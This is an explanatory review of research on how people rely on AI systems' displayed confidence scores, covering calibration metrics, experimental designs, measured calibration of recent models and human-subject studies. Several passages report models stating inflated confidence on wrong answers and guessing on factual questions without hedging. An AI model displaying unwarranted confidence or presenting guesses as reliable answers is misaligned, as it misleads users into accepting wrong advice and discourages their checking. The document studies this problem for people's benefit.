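# How people rely on an AI's displayed confidence when that confidence is miscalibrated

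## What does an AI's displayed confidence mean, and when is it miscalibrated?

Many AI systems that give advice also show how sure they are of it. A diagnostic program lists a disease with "85%" beside it, a document classifier attaches the label "high", and a chatbot opens its reply with "I'm certain" or "I think it's". Displayed confidence is what the user sees or reads about how sure the AI is of a particular answer, whether in numbers, labels or words. The user still decides whether to take the advice or go with her own judgment, and the display is meant to help her choose.

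Reliance means following the AI's advice in a decision. It differs from trust, which is an attitude that researchers measure by asking people. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. A confidence score could reduce both errors if it were a good guide to whether the answer is right. It is often a poor guide, and psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments to see what people do when it is.

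### Calibration and discrimination

An AI is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. The AI is overconfident if fewer are right and underconfident if more are. Discrimination is a separate property that measures how well confidence scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones, whatever the scores' general level. Some papers call it metacognitive sensitivity, a term from psychology.

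The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |confₖ − accₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k, N is the total number of answers, and confₖ and accₖ are the average confidence and the accuracy in that bin. An ECE of 0 means that confidence equals accuracy in every bin, and an ECE of 0.20 means that they differ by 20 percentage points on average. Because the formula takes absolute values, ECE doesn't show whether an AI is overconfident or underconfident, so many researchers also report average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident AI.

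The result also depends on how the researcher draws the bins, as ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) warned in *ConfidenceBench*, a test of stated confidence in 15 language models. They used ten equal bins, while Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, added an eleventh for answers given with exactly 100% confidence. Small differences between ECEs from different papers therefore mean little.

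A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

An AI's confidence can be poorly calibrated and still help separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose an AI answers 100 multiple-choice questions. It shows 90% confidence on 50 of them and gets 35 right (70%), and it shows 60% on the other 50 and gets 20 right (40%). It is overconfident by 20 points in both groups, so its ECE is 0.20. But answers with the higher score are still more likely to be right, and its AUROC is about 0.65. A second AI shows 55% on every question and gets 55 of the 100 right. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, but its AUROC is only 0.5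 because a score that never changes can't help a user decide which answers to trust.

The Brier score, another common measure, also ranks the first, overconfident AI below the uninformative one. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. It reflects both calibration and discrimination. The overconfident AI scores 0.265 and the uninformative one 0.248, so a buyer who relied on either ECE or the Brier score would choose the AI whose confidence display is useless. Relabeling the overconfident AI's scores as 70% and 40%, without changing anything else, lowers its Brier score to 0.225, the best of the three.

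### When an inflated score costs the user something

A user who takes the AI's confidence scores at face value will follow the AI whenever its score is higher than her own chance of being right. Overconfidence hurts her only when the score is above her own chance of being right but the AI's true accuracy is below it.

Suppose an AI shows 90% confidence on half the questions and 60% on the other half, but its true accuracies are 70% and 40%, respectively. A user who is right 65% of the time alone follows the AI where it shows 90% and keeps her own answer where it shows 60%. She gets 67.5% right overall, the best possible here, because she would make the same choices if she knew the true accuracies. A user who is right 75% of the time alone also follows the AI where it shows 90%, which lowers her accuracy on those questions from 75% to 70%. She gets 72.5% right overall, compared with 75% if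 she had ignored the AI.

| User's accuracy alone | With the overconfident AI, scores taken at face value | Best possible with that AI | With the AI that always shows 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 60% | 55% |
| 65% | 67.5% | 67.5% | 65% |
| 75% | 72.5% | 75% | 75% |
| 85% | 77.5% | 85% | 85% |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The loss occurs only when the user's accuracy falls between the AI's true accuracy and the confidence it shows, that is, between 70% and 90% for the higher score or between 40% and 60% for the lower one. Within these ranges, more accurate users lose more because they give up better answers of their own. The 65% user does better with the overconfident AI than with the perfectly calibrated one, which never gives her a reason to follow it.

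The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses the same logic to grade what it calls decision models, which choose from a fixed set of options and attach a probability to each. Its Decision Score is the payoff from accepting an answer when its probability is above a threshold and sending the question elsewhere otherwise, averaged over every possible threshold. This is equivalent to averaging over users of every skill level from 0% to 100%. By this formula, the overconfident AI in the example scores 64.3 out of 100, the constant 55% AI scores 65.1, and the relabelled AI scores 66.3. Inflated confidence therefore lowers the average score by two points, although many individual users lose nothing. That is enough to put the overconfident AI below the constant 55% AI, despite its better discrimination.

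These calculations assume that the user is equally accurate on every question, which is rarely true. Suppose the 65% user is right 80% of the time on the questions where the AI shows 90%, right 50% of the time on the rest, and aware of the difference. Both of the AI's scores now exceed her own chance of being right, so she follows it on every question and gets 55%, ten points less than she would have got without it. If she were 65% accurate on every question, using the same AI would not lower her accuracy. The calculations also assume that people know how accurate they are and read a score as a probability, and only experiments can show whether they do.

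### How experiments measure reliance

In the most informative design, participants judge first and then revise. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave laypeople 30 science questions each and doctors 30 diagnostic cases each. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's answer with a confidence between 50% and 100%, and made a final choice. They then learned the correct answer (outcome feedback) and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

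The analysis counts only the questions on which the participant and the AI at first disagreed, because the AI's influence can't be measured when they agree. The switch rate is the share of these questions on which the participant changed to the AI's answer. Over-reliance is the switch rate when the AI was wrong, and under-reliance is the share of questions on which the participant did not switch when the AI was right. An over-reliance rate of 30% means that participants switched on 30% of the disagreements where the AI was wrong, not that the AI caused 30% of all decisions to be wrong. One drawback of the design is that participants must commit to an answer before they see any advice, which many users outside the laboratory never do.

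Experiments on wording often ask participants to choose between relying on an AI's reply and looking the answer up themselves. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave participants this choice after showing them a hard geography question, such as the capital of Kiribati, and only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's". Since participants never saw the answer, they could not judge its plausibility, and any difference in reliance had to come from the wording. This design is less realistic, because real users see the whole reply and often know something about the subject.

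In a betting task, participants stake money on the AI's answer being right. The size of the stake shows how much they rely on the answer, whereas the other designs record only yes or no. Careless trust can also lose them money. Rathi and colleagues credit Dhuliawala and colleagues with using incentivised games to measure reliance in 2023.

In the last common design, participants predict whether the AI is right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then the AI's claim about which colour had the most dots, with its confidence. Participants marked the claim correct or wrong, learned the outcome, and earned one cent for each right judgment over 50 rounds. The dot counts were secretly equal, so the confidence score was the only usable clue. This design isolates what people believe about the score, but leaves out how they compare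 the AI's ability with their own. Someone who rightly believes that an AI is correct 70% of the time can still be right to overrule it if she is correct 80% of the time, so findings about belief do not carry over directly to decisions.

### What "miscalibrated" has meant in these experiments

Miscalibration has most often meant that the AI's confidence scores are too high or too low overall. Experimenters produce this by changing either the scores or the AI's accuracy. Li and Steyvers fixed the AI's accuracy at 50% and changed the scores. Their overconfident AI typically showed about 88% when it was right and 50% when it was wrong, while their underconfident AI showed about 50% and 12%. Srinivasan and Thomason kept the range of displayed scores the same and lowered the AI's accuracy, from 71% for the calibrated version to 64% for the overconfident one. When participants do worse with an AI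 made overconfident in this second way, part of the reason may be that its advice is worse.

The size of the shift also varies. In the recipe that Srinivasan and Thomason used, an answer shown at 95% is right about 80% of the time, an answer shown at 50% is right about 50% of the time, and the average gap between displayed confidence and accuracy is 7.5 points. Some gaps measured in real models are much larger. The simulated AI of Li and Steyvers had far better discrimination than real models tend to have. Someone who knew the right cut-off could have told its correct claims from its wrong ones 97% of the time. Even their "standard" condition was not strictly calibrated, because the settings imply that a claim shown at 70% was almost always right and one shown at 30% almost always wrong. Its cut-off was, however, in the natural place, at 50%.

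A second kind of miscalibration consists of occasional confident errors. The displayed confidence matches the AI's accuracy on most questions, but the experimenter inserts a few wrong answers with high confidence scores. The average gap between confidence and accuracy may stay small, even though the user has a memorable reason to doubt the display.

The third is the reversed scale, on which higher confidence goes with lower accuracy. Li and Steyvers created this condition by swapping the scores for right and wrong claims. A reversed scale can be as informative as a normal one to users who have worked out that it is reversed, but it misleads everyone else.

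Overconfidence needs a separate definition when an AI expresses confidence in words, because "I'm sure" has no agreed percentage. Researchers distinguish strengtheners, which signal certainty, from weakeners, such as "maybe it's", and from plain statements with neither. Rathi and colleagues had people sort expressions by strength and defined overconfidence as the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong. Under this definition, an AI that is right 95% of the time when it claims certainty has an overconfidence rate of 5%. This rate is therefore not comparable with the gap between a stated percentage and actual accuracy.

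### How well calibrated current models are

How well an AI's displayed confidence matches its accuracy depends on the questions at least as much as on the model. In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues asked 11 language models, released in 2024 and 2025, for the probability that their answers were right. Average confidence was 88%, while average accuracy was 79%. The models were most overconfident on hard material, and nearly all were underconfident on easier tests of science knowledge and reading comprehension. Psychologists have known about the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

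To vary only the difficulty of the task, Michael and colleagues had the models guess a person's age at death from their sex and minimum age, and state the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. For the narrowest window, one year either side, the models stated an average chance of 34.2%, while the true chance, based on life tables, was 9.6%.

The calibration of models released in 2026 still varies from task to task. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a calibration error of only 0.0027 when extracting facts from police crash reports. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy at telling AI-made portraits from photographs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points on the same task, while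 some models tested a month earlier were overconfident by nearly 30.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of solving 87 open conjectures in geometry before attempting them. The average estimate was 61.7%, but the model solved only nine (10.3%), for an ECE of 0.513. The AUROC was nonetheless 0.714, and the model solved 23.5% of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, compared with 7.1% of the others. As in the smaller worked example, the estimates were far too high but still ranked the problems usefully. The size of the gap should be discounted somewhat because the model had picked the problems itself, choosing those where it rated its chances at 50% or better, and selecting on high estimates favours estimates that are too high. The model was also forecasting success at a task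 rather than reporting confidence in a finished answer.

Newer models are not reliably better calibrated. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's later GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna judged whether texts contained hallucinations (fabricated or unsupported claims), their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 16 and 18 points. Model size seems to matter more than release date. On the 200 questions of ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.069, while the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had 0.344, worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models. A single human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had 0.053. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) reports median ECEs between 0.066 and 0.075 for three recent Claude models labelling texts for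 social science.

Discrimination is often the weaker of the two properties. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers between 90% and 100%. Scores that vary so little give the user as little information as the constant 55% did, but they are more reassuring. Claude Fable 5 spread its scores more widely. In one condition of that audit, it was right on 94.8% of the 97 answers it rated at 90% or above and on 65% of the 20 it rated in the 80s, so users had good reason to treat 85% and 95% very differently. Small models can be worse still. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with three to nine billion parameters report near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

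Even the reversed scale occurs in practice, in a weak form. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six models could pick out the answer a 17-year-old had written. Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly more confident when it was wrong, with a correlation of −0.14 between confidence and correctness. The correlation was +0.12 for Claude Fable 5 and indistinguishable from zero for GPT-5.6 Sol.

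The widest comparison of the very latest models measures guessing, which is related to stated confidence but distinct from it. The AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions and records how often a model guesses, rather than declining, when it does not have the answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A model that guesses often could still attach an accurate confidence level, such as 30%, to each guess. Without such a number or a hedge, the user cannot tell a guess from a reliable answer.

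## Do people follow the confidence an AI shows them?

People are more likely to follow an AI's answer when it shows high confidence than when it shows low confidence, at least when both answers come from the same AI. However, in two experiments that compared advice with and without well-calibrated confidence scores, the scores changed what people did but did not make their decisions more accurate.

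### Following the score without gaining from it

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and marital status, taken from 1994 US census data. After 20 practice cases, they judged 40 more, answering alone first and then choosing between their own answer and the AI's. They earned five cents for a right final answer and lost two for a wrong one. Half saw the AI's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these scores matched the AI's accuracy.

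Participants who saw no confidence scores sided with the AI about equally often regardless of its confidence. Those who saw scores sided with it clearly more often than the first group when its confidence was above 80%, and about as often when it was lower. The pattern also held among participants who couldn't see the AI's answer when deciding whether to hand the case over to it. They had no answer to judge, so they were responding to the score itself.

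Showing the AI's confidence scores did not significantly improve the accuracy of final decisions. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 75% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same cases were hard for both. When the AI showed low confidence, people had reason to doubt it but no better answer of their own, because on average they were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level. When it showed high confidence, they mostly agreed with it already. A score helps users decide when to overrule an AI only if they are better judges than it is on some cases, and here they could have identified few such cases.

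The researchers had tried to create such cases. Half the participants worked with an AI that did not use marital status, the most informative of the eight facts, and they knew they had a fact the AI lacked. This advantage made no clear difference to how often they followed the AI. However, leaving out marital status only slightly reduced the AI's accuracy on test data, from 84% to 83%.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) used the same income task in the first of three studies in *Are You Really Sure?*. Among 94 participants, those who saw the AI's well-calibrated scores accepted less wrong advice than those who did not, but they also rejected more right advice, and their accuracy was no better. The scores seem to have made people warier of the AI in general, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that scores made people follow the AI more often overall. One possible reason is that Ma and colleagues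 gave participants only two practice cases with the right answers, compared with 20 in the earlier experiment, so they had seen much less evidence that high scores could be trusted.

A much larger experiment found that confidence affected what people believed more than what they did. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022), 1,224 people predicted whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. Some people saw an AI whose confidence was always between 50% and 80%, and others saw one whose confidence was always between 80% and 100%. The researchers also varied the accuracy they claimed for the AI at the start (60% or 90%) and its actual accuracy on the first 20 cases (55% or 95%). People learned the actual accuracy only after finishing those cases, and then judged 20 more.

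Before participants learned how the AI had done, higher confidence made them think its answers were more likely to be right. For the AI that was right 55% of the time, the increase was 7.2 percentage points. They also switched to its answers slightly more often, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The table gives Rechkemmer and Yin's results for the second 20 cases, as differences between groups measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

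| What differed between groups | Belief that the AI's answers were right | Switching to the AI's answer | Self-reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed confidence, high or low | 0.56 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Claimed accuracy, 90% or 60% | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| Observed accuracy, 95% or 55% | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as only the AI's estimate. They also warn that the effect on belief may be partly an artefact. Participants read the AI's score and then stated their own belief on the same scale from 0 to 1, which made the score easy to copy. Observed accuracy was also an unreliable guide, because in the second half the AI was right on 16 of the 20 cases (80%) in every group. A record of 55% therefore understated its accuracy, and a record of 95% overstated it.

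These findings are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues if people use scores mainly to rank one AI's answers against each other. In the income experiment, each participant saw scores from the whole range and could follow the answers with high scores. In the dating experiment, each participant saw only high scores or only low ones, so the experiment tested whether the general level of the scores matters by comparing different people. Another, simpler explanation is that even the low scores were mostly above the dating participants' own accuracy, which was 54% in the first half and 63% in the second when they answered alone. Someone who knew her own accuracy and took the scores at face value would therefore have followed the AI in either group.

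### Why a confident adviser seems a competent one

Psychologists studied the appeal of confidence in human advisers well before AI systems displayed any. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) ran three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who gave probabilities that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, and the other gave more extreme probabilities and was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments. Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), a press release on experiments by the same two psychologists, reports that two thirds of participants would hire the overconfident adviser, although both advisers had been right about the same number of the 24 stocks.

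In the third experiment, the adviser's confidence also affected how many correct calls the students thought he had made. This suggests that they did not favor the overconfident adviser only for his clear guidance, though a probability of 95% does make a choice between stocks easier than one of 60%. Price and Stone concluded that people use a confidence heuristic, a rule of thumb that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. The third experiment also suggested that people who enjoy thinking hard were, if anything, more drawn to the overconfident adviser, so the heuristic does not seem to come from mental laziness.

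The heuristic is a reasonable first guess because confident people are often more accurate, though the link can be weak. Other experiments found that people stop using it once they notice a confident adviser's error. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) describes a 2007 study by Tenney and colleagues in which participants read hypothetical eyewitness testimony. An error badly damaged a confident witness's credibility but did less harm to a hesitant witness's. Sah and colleagues suspected that the two lines of research produced different results because a witness's mistake is easy to notice, while judging a stock adviser takes more effort.

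To test this, they had people estimate strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders. After making a first estimate, participants heard from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. The adviser gave a ten-pound range with an average confidence of either 95% or 30%, and was either always right or always wrong over five photographs. Participants could then revise their estimates. Influence was measured by how far the estimates moved towards the adviser's figure, where 0 means not at all and 1 means all the way.

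In the first experiment, 184 people learned the true weight after each of these photographs. Accurate advisers had more influence than inaccurate ones (0.84 against 0.54), while an adviser's confidence made no significant difference to their influence. Confidence did affect how participants rated the advisers afterwards. Of the advisers who were always wrong, the confident one scored 2.23 on a five-point scale of credibility and the unconfident one scored 2.84.

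The second experiment, with 377 people, varied how easily participants could find out whether the adviser had been right. Some learned this for free, some never learned it, and others could buy the information for one lottery ticket. Each photograph could earn them at most two tickets.

| Information on the adviser's accuracy | Influence of confident advisers | Influence of unconfident advisers |
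|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 (difference not significant) |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For sale, all participants | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| For sale, those who never bought | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| For sale, those who bought at least once | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Participants without any information treated confidence as a sign of accuracy, and moved almost all the way to the confident adviser's figure whether it was right or wrong. The last two rows need some caution, because participants chose whether to buy, and those who bought may have been more sceptical to begin with. The effect of confidence on buying is better supported, since Sah and colleagues assigned advisers at random. Of the participants with an unconfident adviser, 53% paid to check at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Overconfidence thus discouraged the checking that would have exposed it. Someone who asks an AI a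 factual question is often in a similar position, because she can check the answer but doing so takes time.

When participants knew how accurate their adviser had been, its confidence affected their opinion of the advice but had little effect on whether they followed it. Rechkemmer and Yin found this for an AI, as Sah and colleagues had for human advisers. There is less evidence on how people's responses to the two differ. Rechkemmer and Yin cite earlier research showing that people in an unfamiliar field accept an algorithm's recommendations over other people's, but quickly lose trust in it once they see it err, and that an equal number of correct decisions does not fully restore that trust. This suggests that people trust an AI more than a human adviser at first, but may lose that trust faster. Those findings concern advice in general rather than displayed confidence. A direct test for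 confidence would give all participants the same answers with the same confidence scores, and tell half the participants that a person had produced the answers.

### The user's confidence in herself

To decide whether to follow an AI, a user has to compare its chance of being right with her own, and many people misjudge their own. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, asked 732 participants to estimate the chance that each of 160 people in photographs was over 21. When participants worked alone, 79.5% were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded average accuracy by 10.6 percentage points.

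About two thirds of the participants saw an AI's estimate on half of the photographs. They knew that the AI was calibrated, and that it was better than the average person but worse than the best. The estimates raised their accuracy by 6.9 points, from about 65.5%. People with low ability gained more, as expected, since they had more to learn from the AI. Among people of equal ability, those who judged their own accuracy better also gained more, by 1.4 points for each standard deviation of improvement in calibration. Caplin and colleagues estimate from a regression that people with low ability who knew it gained nearly 10 points, while people with high ability who misjudged themselves gained about 2.7.

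Overconfident participants did relatively worse on photographs where the AI was right, which is consistent with a failure to follow it, while underconfident participants did relatively worse where it was wrong. Among participants who had the AI's help, 68% would have been more accurate if they had copied its answer every time.

Caplin and colleagues also estimated what would happen if everyone judged their own ability correctly. AI help would then narrow the gap between stronger and weaker performers (the 75th and 25th percentiles) by 61%, compared with 34% in the experiment. This is an extrapolation, because they measured people's calibration but did not change it. People who judge their own ability well may also be better at interpreting an AI's probabilities. If so, correcting people's views of their own ability would narrow the gap by less than estimated.

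Ma and colleagues tried to change people's confidence in their own answers. In their first study, people whose confidence was poorly calibrated had accepted more wrong advice and rejected more right advice. Being worse at the task could also explain this correlation. The measures counted every wrong final answer, even when a participant had been wrong from the start and agreed with a wrong AI, so people who were worse at the task would score badly on both.

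Their second study, with 241 people and no AI, compared three ways of calibrating people's confidence in their own answers. One group explained why their answer might be wrong before stating how sure they were. Another placed small bets on their answers. A third worked through 20 extra cases beforehand, learning after each whether they had been right and whether they had been over- or underconfident, and then saw a summary of their record. Explaining and feedback both improved calibration compared with a control group, but betting did not. All three groups were more accurate than the control group, perhaps because the exercises made them think harder. The control group had the worst calibration but rated their own confidence as more appropriate than the explaining and feedback groups rated theirs, so people with poorly calibrated confidence may not realize they need correction.

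In the third study, 117 people worked with an AI that showed its confidence, and about half went through the feedback exercise first. When these trained participants disagreed with the AI, they were more likely than untrained participants to side with whichever of the two was more confident. They rejected correct advice less often, but they did not accept wrong advice significantly less often, and they were no more accurate on the cases where they had at first disagreed with the AI. Their final accuracy was higher than both the untrained group's and the AI's, which was 75%. But they were already right 78% of the time before seeing any advice, so much of the gain came from better judgments of their own.

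The training also had a drawback. Ma and colleagues separated the cases where the AI's confidence matched the outcome (high when it was right, or low when it was wrong) from those where it did not. Trained participants made fewer errors than untrained ones when the confidence matched the outcome, but more when it did not. A user who carefully compares their own confidence with the AI's relies more on the AI's score, and so makes more errors when that score is misleading.

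Even well-calibrated confidence scores can be misleading in individual cases. In the first study, whose set-up the third followed, the AI gave ten answers with an average confidence of 60%, six of them right, and ten with an average of 90%, nine of them right. Average confidence therefore matched accuracy in both groups. But the scores were misleading in seven of the 20 cases, because six right answers had low confidence and one wrong answer had high confidence. An overconfident AI would give more wrong answers with high confidence, and a user who follows whichever of the two is more confident, themselves or the AI, will accept them.

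Self-confidence also affects how people judge an AI when they have no other information about its performance. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that their reliance then depends on how often the AI agrees with them on answers they feel sure about. An overconfident user is sure of some wrong answers, so if she judges the AI this way, she judges it partly by whether it repeats her mistakes.

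### How the AI's confidence changes the user's

An AI's confidence scores may also change how confident users are in their own answers. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people make three rounds of 40 income predictions and state their confidence in each prediction. Participants worked with an AI only in the second round. The AI was right 80% of the time and showed an average confidence of 80.4%, while participants alone were right about 64% of the time. In every round, participants stated their confidence before seeing the AI's answer to that case, so any influence had to come from its scores on earlier cases.

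In the second round, the gap between participants' average confidence and the AI's narrowed by about 0.4 standard deviations. In the third round, without the AI, the gap was still about 0.3 standard deviations narrower than at the start. Some participants who started out more confident than the AI became less confident, and some who started out less confident became more so, while accuracy stayed the same. The results did not differ significantly depending on whether the AI advised participants, worked as an equal partner or made the decisions while they watched. Earlier research had found that people who work in pairs also converge in confidence, but both people adjust, whereas only the user adjusts when the partner is an AI whose scores do not respond to hers.

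Outcome feedback weakened the effect. Participants who received feedback moved less towards the AI, and their gap in the third round was no longer clearly different from their gap in the first. Those without feedback kept most of the change.

The experiment had no group that completed all three rounds without an AI. Most participants began with confidence below 80%, so if confidence rises with practice, that would also have brought them closer to the AI. Li and colleagues acknowledge that other causes of rising confidence may have played a part. They also used only one AI, with one average level of confidence. Giving some people an AI that averaged 60% and others one that averaged 95% could have shown whether people's confidence follows the AI's in both directions.

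If people's confidence does move towards the confidence an AI shows, even accurate scores can make them worse at judging their own accuracy. In the second round, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its level took them further from their own accuracy. More accurate participants were slightly more confident in the first round (a correlation of 0.17), but this correlation was not detectable in the second and third rounds. Among participants who received AI advice, those with worse-calibrated confidence rejected correct advice more often and made less accurate final decisions, although they also accepted incorrect advice less often.

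A displayed score can therefore mislead a user about both the AI and herself, and the two errors can work against each other. Suppose a well-calibrated AI shows 90% confidence on half the questions and 70% on the other half. A user who knows she is right 65% of the time will follow the AI throughout and get 80% right. If its scores raise her confidence in herself to 75%, she will keep her own answers where it shows 70%, and her accuracy will fall to 77.5%.

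The overconfident AI in the earlier example shows 90% confidence on half of the questions and 60% on the other half, but is right only 70% and 40% of the time. A user who is right 55% of the time and takes these scores at face value will follow the AI on every question and also be right 55% of the time. If seeing the scores raises her confidence in herself to 65%, she will keep her own answers where the AI shows 60%, and her accuracy will rise to 62.5%. Her overconfidence protects her only where it exceeds the AI's displayed confidence, and she still takes the 90% scores at face value.

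People's confidence in their final decisions also moves toward the AI's. Among participants who received the AI's advice, Li and colleagues found that average confidence was within about 8 points of the AI's for first answers and within about 3 points for final decisions. This is partly sensible, because someone who adopts the AI's answer should also adopt its chance of being right. But if the AI is overconfident, that person may pass on the inflated figure as their own to people who never saw the AI's score.

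## How much more wrong advice do people accept when the score is too high?

The most direct test is to raise an AI's confidence scores without changing its answers. A team at the National University of Singapore did this in 2024 with 126 people, who sorted photographs by city. When the scores were ten points too high on average, participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one about 65% more often than when the average score matched the AI's accuracy. This reduced their gain from using the AI by roughly two fifths.

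### Scores ten points too high

Each photograph came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants chose a city, saw the AI's choice with its confidence shown as a percentage and a coloured bar, and then made a final choice. They practised on ten photographs, answered a survey about the AI, and then judged 30 more. They never learned which answers were right. Without the AI's help, people identified 65.1% of such photographs correctly.

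The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone. Its average score was 60% for one group of 42 people (underconfident), 70% for another (well calibrated) and 80% for the last (overconfident).

| | Average score 60% | Average score 70% | Average score 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate | 40.5% | 57.0% | 69.6% |
| Misuse rate | 29.6% | 28.2% | 41.3% |
| Disuse rate | 83.3% | 73.0% | 73.2% |
| Rise in accuracy, in points | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 |

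Overconfidence clearly raised over-reliance, which the team calls misuse, and underconfidence clearly raised under-reliance, which it calls disuse. It seems odd, though, that people adopted the AI's answer 57% of the time but failed to use its right answers 73% of the time.

The answer lies in what each rate is a percentage of. The team defined all three as percentages of "tasks": those on which the participant switched to the AI's answer (adoption), switched to a wrong AI answer (misuse), or did not switch to a right one (disuse). They cannot all be percentages of the same 30 photographs. The AI was wrong on only nine, and 41% of 30 is more than twelve. The following formulas fit the published figures:

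adoption = switches to the AI's answer / photographs on which the participant and the AI first disagreed

misuse = switches to a wrong AI answer / all switches to the AI's answer

disuse = 1 − (switches to a right AI answer / 21 photographs on which the AI was right)

The disuse formula is almost certainly correct, because it turns every published rate into a whole number of switches, such as exactly 238 switches by 42 people in the calibrated group. The misuse formula is less certain, but dividing by the nine wrong answers instead would give fractions of a switch, and dividing by the disagreements with wrong answers would be inconsistent with the accuracy figures. If the misuse formula is right, 41% and 28% are the shares of people's switches that went to wrong answers, not the shares of wrong advice that they accepted.

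The disuse rate is high because its formula counts people who already agreed with the AI's correct answer as failing to switch to it. The groups can still be compared, since the AI was right on 21 photographs in each.

A simpler measure from the same data is the number of right answers people gave up. If people who changed their answer always switched to the AI's, this number equals the number of wrong answers they corrected minus their net gain in right answers.

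| Per person, over 30 photographs | Average score 60% | Average score 70% | Average score 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected by switching | 3.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Right answers given up | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Net gain | 2.0 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Share of possible corrections missed | 52% | 23% | 23% |
| Share of right answers given up when the AI was wrong | 26% | 36% | 59% |

The last two rows are estimates that assume people's first answers were right 65.1% of the time, whether the AI was right or wrong. They approximate under-reliance and over-reliance as most experiments define them, and the harm looks different in them than in the published rates. By these estimates, when the AI contradicted a right answer, people gave up their answer a little over a third of the time if the scores were accurate on average, and well over half the time if the scores were ten points too high. A different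 assumption about people's first answers would change both figures but not the ratio between them.

Overconfidence made people switch more often, and nearly all the additional switches were to wrong answers. One reason may be that people with the calibrated AI had already made most of the corrections available to them. The groups were also too small to rule out up to about one extra correction per person. Underconfidence made people switch less often. On average, each person made about two fewer corrections and only 0.5 fewer switches from right answers to wrong ones.

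Overconfidence and underconfidence reduced the gain in accuracy by similar amounts. The gain was 4.7 points smaller with the overconfident AI than with the calibrated one (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 7.9), and 5.4 points smaller with the underconfident AI (2.1 to 8.7).

### Why people lost by following a better judge

If a user takes an inflated score at face value, it reduces her accuracy only when her own chance of being right is between the AI's accuracy and its score, here between 70% and 80%. People were right 65.1% of the time on average, which is below that range, but they knew some photographs better than others. Someone who half recognised a building might have had a 75% chance of being right, and would have done better to keep her own answer than to accept one marked 80%.

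The final accuracies fit this account. Unaided people were right 65.1% of the time, and adding the gains puts people with the calibrated AI at about 77%. That is better than they or the AI did alone, so they must have been fairly good at choosing when to follow it. People with the overconfident AI reached about 72%, only slightly above the AI's own 70%.

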